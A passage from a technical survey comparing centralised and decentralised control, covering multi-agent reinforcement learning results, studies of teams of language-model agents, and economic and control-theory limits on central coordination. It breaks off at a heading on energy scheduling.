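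The system works as long as at least $k$ of its four components work, so it has no redundancy at $k = 4$ and the most at $k = 1$. With only four components, the planning algorithm SARSOP can compute a near-optimal central policy, which serves as the baseline. The table shows how much more the other policies cost than this baseline, using the best of ten training runs for each algorithm. The seven decentralised algorithms are DCMAC and six whose agents act only on the condition of their own component.

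| Components that must work | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the near-optimal central policy | 747.5 | 303.9 | 138.6 | 50.4 |
| Single learner choosing joint actions (DDQN) | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Full information, separate choices (DCMAC) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| Best algorithm that acts locally | −0.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Mean of the seven decentralised algorithms | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
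| The same mean, in units of cost | 2.0 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Best fixed inspection-and-repair rule | 22.1% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 39.2% |

The mean gap rises steadily with redundancy. Bhustali and colleagues found the same trend with two or three components, without the charge for sending someone out, and with a smaller failure penalty. But part of the rise comes from the denominator. The absolute excess cost is highest when two components must work and lower when one is enough, but the percentage still rises because a system that needs only one working component costs so little to maintain.

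Redundancy makes coordination hard because the value of one agent's repair depends on what the others do. Suppose two components have failed, repairs cost 50 and 30, and system failure costs 240. If the system needs both components, both agents should repair. If it needs only one, only the agent with the cheaper repair should act.

VDN learns the same preferences whether the system needs one component or two. Averaged over the other agent's actions, repairing is better than doing nothing by 70 for agent 1 and by 90 for agent 2, so both agents repair. When the system needs only one component, this costs 80 when 30 would be enough. In that case, the closest monotonic fit gives the same value, about −53, to every outcome with at least one repair, so it does not favour one repair over two. The same difficulty arises in covering problems, where a second agent on a resource adds nothing.

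In the experiment with $k = 1$, the near-optimal policy maintains the two components cheapest to repair and lets the others fail. DCMAC's best run maintained only one, and its other runs cost about the same. Four of the ten runs of a central learner that chose joint actions also ended at this cost. Maintaining only one component looks like a local optimum, because maintaining a second probably lowers the cost only if the agent maintaining the first also changes its schedule.

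The best local policy came from IACC-PS, which uses a central critic in training. Two agents each repaired their component every five periods, three periods apart, without inspections or a shared clock. After a repair, an agent's estimate of its component's condition always worsens in the same way, so the agent can use the estimate to track the time since the repair.

These results only put an upper limit on the information loss. The best possible local policy can't cost more than the best one found, so missing information accounts for at most 6.3 points of any gap to the baseline at $k = 1$. VDN's gap there was 15.4 percent, so at least nine points of it are training loss. DCMAC lost 6.8 percent with full information, so agents can lose that much through training alone. At $k = 3$, even the central learner was 2.9 percent above the baseline, worse than most of the local algorithms, so a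 gap of about 2 percent there is weak evidence about the effect of decentralisation.

The gaps may be larger than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, SARSOP ran out of time after 48 hours, and its approximate lower bound for $k = 1$ is 43.7, so the true optimum could be below 50.4 and the gap for the best local policy could be as high as 23 percent. Second, the figures come from the best run of each algorithm. The median IACC-PS run had a gap of about 10 percent instead of 6.3, and two of the ten runs of a fully local algorithm had costs more than four times the baseline.

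### A shared price for electricity

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. In its simulation, seven buildings with solar panels and batteries try to minimise their electricity bills. The buildings are connected only by a shared limit, which requires their total use of the grid to stay, on average, below 27 percent of peak demand.

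An extra price on grid electricity can coordinate the buildings. Each building independently learns a policy that takes this price as an input. When the policies run, each building keeps its own copy of the price, which it raises if it uses more than an equal share of the limit and lowers otherwise. It then moves its copy slightly towards the average of its neighbours' copies. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues compared this method with a central "oracle" that sets one price from the buildings' total use.

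Over ten pairs of runs, the buildings that exchanged prices with neighbours paid 0.086 percent more than those with the oracle, with a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points. Both versions always met the limit. Without any exchange, the two buildings with the highest demand raised their prices to the maximum, and the team met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely.

The gap is about a hundredth of the one in the most redundant maintenance system, mainly because the two gaps measure different losses. Here both versions use the same trained policies, so their training loss mostly cancels out, leaving the loss from agreeing on a single number through neighbours. The buildings also don't duplicate one another's work, whereas the maintenance agents can.

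The test was also fairly mild. The average price was 1.49 with local exchange and 2.11 with the oracle, yet grid use was almost identical, at about 5 percent below the limit. The policies evidently don't respond much to the price in this range. In theory, one price is enough to reach the optimum in this problem, but only if each building responds to it optimally. Comparing two versions with the same policies can't show whether the buildings do.

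Local control can look better or worse than central control depending on which central policy it is compared with. Rogalski and Welikala (2026), in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, trained four agents to patrol a network and keep uncertainty about certain points low. Their local policies left 26 percent less uncertainty than a learned central policy. The central policy needed so much computing that the researchers could train it with only one random seed. But a simple rule with full knowledge of the network left 35 percent less uncertainty than the local policies, so the local policies left 54 percent more than the rule.

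### Critics with information that the agents lack

A central critic can make training harder as well as easier. In the tiger game, a critic that knows where the tiger is would judge an agent's guess by a fact the agent could not have known. In *TANDEM*, Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that reduces this mismatch.

TANDEM evaluates one critic twice, once with the full state and once with only what the agent can observe. Each evaluation gives an estimate of whether the agent's action was better or worse than expected. If the two estimates agree on this, the agent learns from the one based on its own observations. If they disagree, TANDEM mixes in the full-state estimate, giving it more weight when the disagreement is larger. Training also pulls both evaluations towards the same target, so they should disagree less over time.

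Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested TANDEM on nine versions of three tasks, in which teams search for targets, collect samples or fight fires. Six versions hide information from the agents, and three are controls that remove the difference in information between critic and agents. TANDEM had the highest average reward in eight of the nine. In the larger search task it earned 6.91, compared with 5.48 for MAPPO, a standard method with a central critic. In the hardest fire task MAPPO earned more, 315.3 against 306.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

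The controls help separate the two losses. When Saleh Abadi and colleagues added noise to the sampling agents' observations and hid the nearby area from them, MAPPO's reward fell by 19 percent, from 39.19 to 31.68, while TANDEM's fell by 8 percent, from 41.16 to 37.79. The agents lost the same information under both methods, so part of MAPPO's larger fall is loss from training.

However, TANDEM also scored higher than MAPPO in the controls, by 48.00 to 42.40 in the fire task, although both methods update the agents in the same way there. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than the update, perhaps the design of its critic. In the larger search task, a variant that learned only from the full-state estimate scored 9.10, well above the complete method. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such estimates mislead the agents.

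Each result also comes from a single training run. Even with IACC-PS, ten training runs in the maintenance study differed in cost by up to 9 percent, so TANDEM's smaller leads could be due to chance. The TANDEM study has no near-optimal central policy as a baseline, so its rewards can be used to rank the methods but not to measure the efficiency gap.

### Changing incentives during learning

The agents in these experiments work towards a common total. Selfish learners can also lose efficiency through conflicting interests.

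*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) lets agents reduce this loss while they learn. Each agent starts by keeping 99 percent of its own reward or loss and spreads the rest among the others. It can change these shares, but they always add up to 100 percent, so the team's total stays the same. OpenAI Five, an earlier team of agents for the video game Dota 2, mixed rewards in a similar way, but OpenAI's engineers increased the sharing by hand.

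To decide when an agent should change its shares, Gemp and colleagues applied the smoothness argument to the small region that the next learning step can reach. This gives an upper limit on a "local" price of anarchy, which each agent can estimate from its own losses. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its shares while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. If an agent can't calculate the effect of a change, it tries a random change for a while and moves the other way if its results get worse.

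D3C was tested on a version of Braess's network with four drivers, who take 65 minutes each without the shortcut and 80 minutes with it, a ratio of 1.23. D3C reduced the average ratio of travel time to the optimum to nearly 1. In a game where each of two agents can collect the other's coins at the other's expense, D3C came close to the reward of agents trained to maximise the total, with occasional relapses. In a game where five players eat apples but someone has to clean the river, agents trained to maximise the total always split into three eaters and two cleaners. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something.

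The method is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. If all agents shared their rewards equally, they would have a common goal, and games with a common goal can have worse equilibria than games between selfish agents. The experiments also measure where the learners ended up, which may be much better than the worst equilibrium.

Later work also changes what agents learn from. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) cites D3C and addresses incentives when the underlying rewards change. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates a learner that can move fast and pollute, move slowly, or take a detour that reduces pollution at its own expense. When another party paid a simple subsidy, the learner took the detour more often, especially early on, and pollution built up more slowly.

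## The gap measured in teams of language-model agents

The agents in the previous section learned each task from rewards, whereas an agent built on a large language model starts with general abilities. The model reads the task, reasons in text, calls tools such as a web search, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Several such agents can write to one another, so they can work as a team without special training.

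A single agent that does all the work is the closest equivalent here to centralised control, because it sees every result and chooses every step. It can still fall well short of the optimum, since a model can do only a limited amount of exploration and reasoning on one task. A team can therefore perform better or worse than a single agent.

### Five ways to organise the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of which had three working agents.

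| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | It does everything itself | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | They work separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Debating peers | They all exchange messages over several rounds and settle on an answer | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator | One agent divides up the task, checks the others' results and combines them | 27.7 |
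| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the others, who can also talk to one another | 44.3 |

Researchers in this field usually call the orchestrated team "centralised". It lies between centralised and decentralised control, because the orchestrator assigns the work but each agent chooses its own steps and sees only its own part.

### Where teams gain and where they lose

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same for every arrangement. The table shows a single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, on five of the six benchmarks, and the relative change in that rate with each kind of team.

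| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Debating peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over many web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
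| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, an orchestrator lowered success by 19.2 percent and independent agents raised it by 1.7 percent. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 percent.

The largest gain, 80.8 percent (80.9 in the first version of the study), came on financial questions that split into separate parts. One agent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third could examine its operations, while a single agent had to do these tasks in turn. Crafting an item in Minecraft cannot be split this way. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item in three turns. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the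 third did anything useful.

Independent agents achieved about 70 percent of the gain on financial questions without exchanging messages, so most of that gain did not come from coordination. Peers did better than an orchestrator on web search and office tasks, but by only a few percentage points.

Kim and colleagues aimed to give every arrangement the same computing budget, and they report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, about a word long). But a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating peers could take 27 between them and an orchestrator's three agents could take 45. The single agent also had three times as many successes per token as the orchestrated team but almost the same overall success rate, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the teams' gain on financial questions may therefore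 come from doing more work. The extra steps also make the teams' losses in Minecraft more striking.

### What error amplification measures

The study's best-known figures are its error amplification factors: 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating peers, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. The first figure does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because a single agent failed on 53 percent of tasks and failing on every task would be less than twice as many.

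Kim and colleagues define two factors. The task-level factor compares failure rates:

$$A^{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks that the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks that one agent fails}}.$$

Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. For independent agents, the average success rate was 37.0 percent for the team and 46.6 percent for one agent, so the failure rates were 63.0 and 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.18. The larger figures are trace-level factors, which estimate how much extra work failures between agents cause, based on the tokens in the record of each run.

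The trace-level factor is hard to interpret. Independent agents have the highest value, but the same study finds no coordination failures among them because they do not coordinate. Each arrangement has a single value for all benchmarks and models, so the factor cannot show whether errors spread more on some tasks than on others. When Kim and colleagues included it in a statistical model of success rates, it had no significant effect of its own ($p = 0.658$).

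Other measurements give better evidence that checking helps. Teams whose agents checked one another's work made on average 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6 percent more. But the study only joined the independent agents' answers and did not test a vote among the three, which would have been an easy way to remove some errors.

### The 45 percent threshold

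Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This figure comes from their statistical model, in which the effect of a larger team is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,b,$$

where $b$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at $b = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent.

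The idea is plausible, since a team has less to add where one agent rarely fails, but the threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 0.236 estimate is significant if all 260 configurations count as independent ($p = 0.004$), but not after correcting for their coming from only six benchmarks ($p = 0.105$). Kim and colleagues call the saturation effect their most robust finding, but the term that remains significant after this correction shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do well. On Workbench, peers improved on a single agent that already succeeded on 63 percent of tasks.

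### Facts divided among agents

In Kim and colleagues' tests, any one agent could in principle find everything it needed. Other studies divide the necessary facts among the agents, so they must communicate.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the hidden profile, an experiment that psychologists use with human groups. Every member receives some shared facts and a private clue, and the group can identify the correct option only by combining the clues. They tested 15 models from four families on HiddenBench, their benchmark of 65 such tasks, five of them from published experiments with people. The groups often chose a wrong answer although their members together had enough information, and a model's size or general reasoning ability did not reliably predict how well its groups did. Human groups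 have a similar weakness. An analysis of many such experiments, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that people spent far more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one of them had.

A wrong group answer could result from facts that nobody mentioned or from bad reasoning about facts that everybody had. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps to separate these causes. In one setting, three agents divide ten tasks among themselves. Each sees its own resources and part of the shared ones, and a leader among them makes the final decision after at most six rounds of discussion. Together the agents see everything, so a perfect team could reach the optimum, which a solver computes. The score is the team's reward as a percentage of the optimal reward, and a plan that uses more resources than are available scores 0.

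Wang and colleagues compared this team with a single agent that receives all the observations and decides at once, and with an "oracle" team whose members all receive every observation and discuss them. The difference between the oracle team and the ordinary team is the loss from dividing the observations among the members. The oracle team's remaining shortfall from 100 is a loss from reasoning, since its members have all the observations.

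| Model | Divided facts, discussion | All facts, one agent | All facts, discussion | Loss from dividing the facts | Loss from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 34.3 | 12.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 5.3 | 45.0 |

With the two weaker models, the team with divided facts did slightly better than the single agent that had all of them, although for GLM-4.7 the difference is well within the margin of error. Merging the facts did not itself hurt performance, since the oracle team did best with every model. The single agent decided in one attempt, while the teams could notice and correct mistakes during discussion. With a solver available, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 as a team and 44.8 as a single agent, mainly because more than half of the single agent's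 plans broke a resource limit.

The two losses are not independent. With the solver, the score of GPT-4.1-mini's oracle team rose from 55.0 to 96.3, so the model's loss from reasoning almost disappeared. But its loss from dividing the facts grew from 5.3 to 28.3, because a solver cannot find the right plan from wrong or missing inputs. Stronger models often ignored the solver. GPT-5.1's agents never adopted the solver's last solution exactly, even though these solutions would have averaged 96.7 and the agents' own plans scored 76.1.

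### What a message must contain

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three sources of the loss from dividing facts among agents: messages that cannot carry the necessary information, senders that leave out what matters, and readers that misuse what they receive.

Agents often exchange conclusions, such as the probability that a machine is faulty, instead of facts. This works if their observations are independent given the true state. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and three sensors that are each right 70 percent of the time all indicate a fault. Multiplying the odds gives $(7/3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 percent. Averaging the three reports would give 70 percent.

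Probabilities can also be useless. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one the customer received, and all combinations are equally likely. Each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance of a match, whatever it saw, so the reports reveal nothing, while the two facts settle the question. Chu and Shen measure this loss as

$$\Delta = H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U),$$

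where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome $Y$, $S$ is what all agents know, $P$ is their exact probability reports and $U$ is their private observations. In the connector example it is one full bit. In nine versions of another task, the additional error of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched this formula to within 0.03 bits. On 60 problems about matching orders to products, pooled probabilities gave 44 correct answers and forwarded facts gave 60.

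An agent may not know which of its information another agent needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. If the first agent has to send its message without knowing the question, it must in effect send the whole manual. If the other agent asks first, a 64-entry manual requires only six bits for the question and one for the answer. With 64 tokens for messages, the agents answered 74 of 100 questions correctly without asking and all 100 when they asked first. But asking had no advantage once the sender used a compact code that fitted the whole manual into the limit.

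An agent that receives all the information may still fail to use it. With a manual of 1,024 entries, the Qwen model received the complete table but gave only 22 correct answers out of 25. With a reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096, it got all 25 right, so the three errors came from too little reasoning, not from missing information.

### Finding the agent that can help

An agent in a large network may not know which other agents have the tools it needs. In *DecArena*, Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026) built networks of 10 to 1,000 agents, most with an average of about six neighbours per agent. Each agent sees only its own tools, its neighbours and the messages it receives, as in a Dec-POMDP. One agent receives a task that needs one or more specific tools, each held by a single agent somewhere in the network. It can send requests to its neighbours, who can pass them on.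 A path to every tool always exists, so the best possible success rate is 100 percent.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain agents | 5.2% |
| Agents with instructions to seek and give help | 7.8% |
| First agent also knows a shortest route to each tool | 33.6% |
| Every agent forwards requests to all neighbours | 40.6% |
| GraphHarness | 53.7% |

These results are for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Instructions to collaborate hardly helped, so the main problem was not that agents didn't try to collaborate. Missing information about the network explains part of the failure, but two thirds of the tasks still failed when the first agent had the route. The agents along the way had to identify what to pass on, and the results had to come back and be entered correctly into the next tool.

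Cheng and colleagues' own method, GraphHarness, lets neighbours exchange short summaries of where tools are before the tasks start. Over several rounds, the summaries travel several links, much as in the local algorithms of earlier sections. The agents then remember which neighbours were helpful. GraphHarness took less effort per task than forwarding to everyone, but it succeeded on only 53.7 percent of tasks. One agent that deliberately sent requests in the least promising direction cut that rate to 22.5 percent.

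Cheng and colleagues have no result for a central agent with a list of all the tools, because the list exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). DecArena therefore measures the distance from the optimum, but not the distance from any central agent that could be built with this model.

### Agreement without negotiation

Agents that all have the same information may need few messages. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with two to six robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. Every robot's model saw the whole map. Each robot ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged their rankings once. If two robots wanted the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it. If they disagreed, they tried once more, and a random draw settled any remaining disagreement.

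In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, and robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. If robot 1 gets it, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 gets it, both finish within 5 steps, so both should name robot 2 to take G.

Sinishaw and colleagues ran 500 trials per model on 100 maps and measured the steps until the last robot arrived.

| Method | Average steps | Same choice at first attempt |
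|---|---|---|
| Optimal assignment | 13.17 | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.74 | 96.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 13.78 | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 15.37 | 95.9% |
| Nearest goal, lower-numbered robot first | 16.11 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.07 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.36 | 60.6% |

The two Gemma models came within 5 percent of the optimum, while the simple nearest-goal rule was 22 percent above it. Since the robots lacked no information and the Gemma robots almost always agreed, the small remaining gap must come mainly from their choices. They settle each conflict separately, which may not give the best assignment for the whole team. Qwen2.5-VL's robots agreed almost as often, but their poor initial rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts.

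These results probably overstate how well decentralised control works, because all robots on a team ran copies of the same model with nearly identical prompts. A team of different models might agree less often.

A fixed rule can make agents agree when they don't do so by themselves. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated four defenders trying to keep intruders out of an area. Intruders got in during 29 percent of the runs when each defender chose its own task and 32 percent when one model commanded all four, which is not clearly different. The figure fell to 15 percent when the defenders bid for tasks in an automatic auction, which stopped several of them from chasing the same intruder. The same kind of duplication causes losses in covering problems. Three of the four network conditions behind these figures involved lost messages or short radio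 range, to which the commander was especially vulnerable, so the results don't show how good its plans would be on a perfect network.

### Older findings and stronger models

Some of these conclusions have already changed with newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues tested three language models they had not used to fit their statistical model.

| Model | One agent | Independent agents | Debating peers | Orchestrator | Hybrid |
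|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% | 40% |

Independent agents had done much worse than a single agent on this benchmark, but with both Gemini models they did slightly better than a single agent. Peers no longer had a consistent advantage over an orchestrator. The statistical model had correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of the held-out cases among the original models, but for all three newer models it wrongly predicted that hybrids would do best, succeeding 56 percent of the time. Its predictions of the best arrangement therefore do not carry over reliably to newer models.

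Stronger models also avoid the simplest failures to share facts. In another of Wang and colleagues' settings, two agents plan a menu together, with the numbers for ingredient stocks and guests' preferences divided between them. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6 as a single agent with all the numbers but only 12.1 as a team. GPT-5.1 scored 96.7 alone and 95.6 as a team.

This does not overturn the finding of Li, Naito and Shirado that stronger models are not reliably better at combining facts. When Wang and colleagues described the guests' preferences in words, with some details missing, GPT-5.1 scored 90.7 as a single agent and 56.0 as a team. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose team had done worse than GPT-5.1's on the numerical menus, scored 92.5 as a single agent and 78.5 as a team. The missing details also affected the single agents, so they can explain only about 9 of the 44 points by which GPT-5.1's team fell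 short of the optimum.

Wang and colleagues tested only models from 2025 and switched off their built-in reasoning to make the comparison fair. The lookup errors that Chu and Shen reported disappeared when the reader could reason for longer, so the agent teams in Wang and colleagues' experiment would probably lose less with reasoning switched on.

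## What central control costs

An ideal central controller knows at every moment what all the agents know and has unlimited computing power. It can always do at least as well as decentralised control, because it could work out what each agent would have done and order that. The efficiency ratio uses this ideal controller as its benchmark. A real controller has to collect its information from agents who may lie, and the information is out of date by the time it acts.

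### How much the centre must be told

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge needed to run an economy never exists in one place. Much of it is what people know about their own circumstances, and prices let them coordinate without passing it on. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

Oskar Lange had answered an earlier form of this objection in the 1930s. He proposed that a planning board could announce prices, raise them where shortages appeared and lower them where goods piled up, without learning how each factory worked. In the 1960s he added that a computer could solve the same equations in under a second.

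Leonid Hurwicz turned the dispute into a mathematical question about how many numbers agents must exchange to be sure that an allocation is efficient. Segal (2006) recounts the answer that grew out of work by Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter. If preferences are convex, which rules out indivisible goods, no continuous procedure can verify efficiency with fewer numbers than a market equilibrium uses.

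Allocating indivisible goods takes far more communication. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that any procedure that finds the best way to divide $L$ items between two agents must also reveal a price for each of the $2^L - 1$ possible bundles. That is 1,023 prices for ten items and about a billion for thirty.

A simple case shows why the communication grows so fast. Suppose agent 1 values any bundle with fewer than half of the items at 0 and any with more than half at 1. Each bundle with exactly half of the items is worth either 0 or 1, in a pattern that only agent 1 knows. Agent 2 values a bundle at 1 if agent 1 values the remaining items at 0, and at 0 otherwise. Every division of the items then has a total value of 1.

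Now suppose that two different patterns, $v$ and $w$, led to the same conversation. Each agent's messages depend only on its own valuation and what it has heard, so the conversation, and the division it ends in, would also be the same if agent 1 had $v$ and agent 2 had the opposite of $w$, or if agent 1 had $w$ and agent 2 had the opposite of $v$. But the patterns differ on some bundle, so a total of 2 is possible in one of these mixed cases. Any division that achieves it gives 0 in the other, where 1 is always possible, so no single division is best in both. Every pattern therefore needs its own conversation, and the agents must exchange at least $\binom{L}{L/2}$ bits in the worst case. This is 252 bits for ten items and about 155 million for thirty.

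A much simpler procedure is to sell all the items together to whoever values them more. With two agents, this guarantees half of the optimum and needs one number from each. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any larger share for all valuations again takes an exponential amount of communication. According to them, finding the exact optimum still takes exponential communication when valuations are submodular. These limits also apply to agents who negotiate among themselves, so they give decentralised control no advantage.

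### Getting truthful reports

Hurwicz also pointed out that agents may misreport what they know if doing so benefits them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism removes this incentive by charging each agent for the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose a centre has two identical time slots to allocate. A needs both and values the pair at 10. B and C need one each, which B values at 7 and C at 5. The best allocation gives one slot to B and one to C, for a total value of 12. Without B, the centre would give both slots to A, and the others would get a total value of 10. With B present they get 5, so B pays the difference, 5. Without C, the others would again get 10. With C present they get 7, so C pays 3.

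If the centre accepted every report without charging for slots, A could claim 13 and get both. Under the mechanism, A would have to pay the 12 that B and C lose, for slots worth only 10 to it. In general, an agent's value minus its payment equals the system welfare minus the welfare the others could have had without it. The agent's report cannot change what the others could have had, so the agent does best if the centre maximises the true system welfare, which requires a truthful report. This is the marginal contribution rule from utility design, applied through monetary payments.

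The mechanism is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose A values the two slots at 15 and should get them. If B and C each claim to value one slot at 15, they win and pay nothing, because neither one's win appears to reduce the total value the others get. The centre must also find the exact optimum, which is often NP-hard. If it uses an approximation instead, agents may again gain by lying.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no mechanism that leaves both free to refuse can always produce the efficient outcome without outside money to cover the payments.

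For example, suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. The centre must cover the difference, which equals the whole gain from the trade. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism lets them trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. It achieves 84 percent of the possible gain, and the other 16 percent is lost to private information alone. An authority that could force both to take part could avoid this loss.

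Participants' freedom to leave also matters in systems without payments. In *The Optimization Trilemma*, Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026) simulated households scheduling appliances and cyclists choosing bike stations. Optimising only for system efficiency distributed discomfort unevenly among participants, and they warn that those who bear too much may drop out.

### Acting on old data

A controller that collects data from more agents may have to wait longer for it. Suppose five vehicles drive in a ring formation and random disturbances push each one off its position. Without corrections, the variance of each vehicle's position error would grow by 1 per second. Each vehicle corrects its position at a speed proportional to the differences between its own error and those of the vehicles it receives data from, using readings that are $\tau$ seconds old.

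The errors of the five vehicles can be split into four independent patterns, apart from a drift of the whole formation, which doesn't matter here. If the corrections reduce a pattern at rate $\lambda$, its variance settles at

$$\frac{1 + \sin \lambda\tau}{2\lambda \cos \lambda\tau}.$$

The variance is lowest when $\lambda\tau = \cos\lambda\tau$, or about 0.739, where it equals $1.53\,\tau$. Weaker corrections let errors build up, and stronger ones overreact to errors that have already changed. So the best achievable variance is proportional to the age of the data.

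If every vehicle receives data from all the others, a single setting corrects all four error patterns at the best rate. If each vehicle receives data only from its two neighbours, the corrections reduce some patterns 2.6 times as fast as others, so no single setting is best for all four.

| Each vehicle listens to | Age of data | Mean squared error per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Its two neighbours | 1 second | 1.45 |
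| All four others | 1 second | 1.23 |
| All four others | 2 seconds | 2.45 |

When the data are equally old, vehicles perform better if they listen to every other vehicle than if they listen only to their neighbours. If they share a fixed bandwidth and twice as many messages take twice as long, listening only to neighbours is much better. The two approaches perform equally well when the extra messages make the data 19 percent older.

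*Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) established this trade-off for networks in which delays grow with the number of links. It studied agents that control their speed, like the vehicles here, and agents that control their acceleration. If delays grow fast enough, a controller that links each agent only to its nearest neighbours can outperform one that links all agents to each other. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) concludes that central control is generally suboptimal under such delays, and shows how to explicitly find the best number of links.

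The centralised design performs worse here because collecting the extra data makes all of the data older. If a controller received the neighbours' readings just as quickly and the other readings later, it could ignore the late ones and do at least as well as a controller that uses only the neighbours' readings.

### Losing the centre or its messages

If the central controller fails and the agents have no local rules to fall back on, the system may achieve nothing. Suppose local control reaches 90 percent of the optimum, while central control reaches 100 percent when the controller works and zero when it fails. Central control is then better on average only if the controller works more than 90 percent of the time.

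Lost messages have a more gradual effect. Guo, Karlovitz and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *The Price of Anarchy: Centralized versus Distributed Resource Allocation Trade-offs*, using 60 agents that had to carry out 130 tasks, 100 of which appeared during the run. They split the agents into one or more groups, each with an auctioneer that assigned tasks within the group. Messages were more likely to fail over longer distances.

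With perfect communication, the sixty agents completed the most tasks under a single auctioneer. As communication got worse, several groups, each with its own auctioneer, did better because messages had less far to travel. With too many groups, the results fell again, since a small group may lack the skills a task needs. In the second-worst communication setting, three groups worked best on a grid 100 units wide and seven on a grid 200 units wide.

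When jammers blocked nearby messages, the best number of groups rose by about one on average. Even when fewer than 1 percent of communication attempts succeeded, the agents completed just over 30 percent of the required work. The auctioneers also kept a stand-in for each agent, which could bid while the agent was out of contact. This improved performance by 10 to 20 percent, so a centre can recover part of the loss by estimating the bids of agents it cannot reach.

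### Energy scheduling with and without a centre

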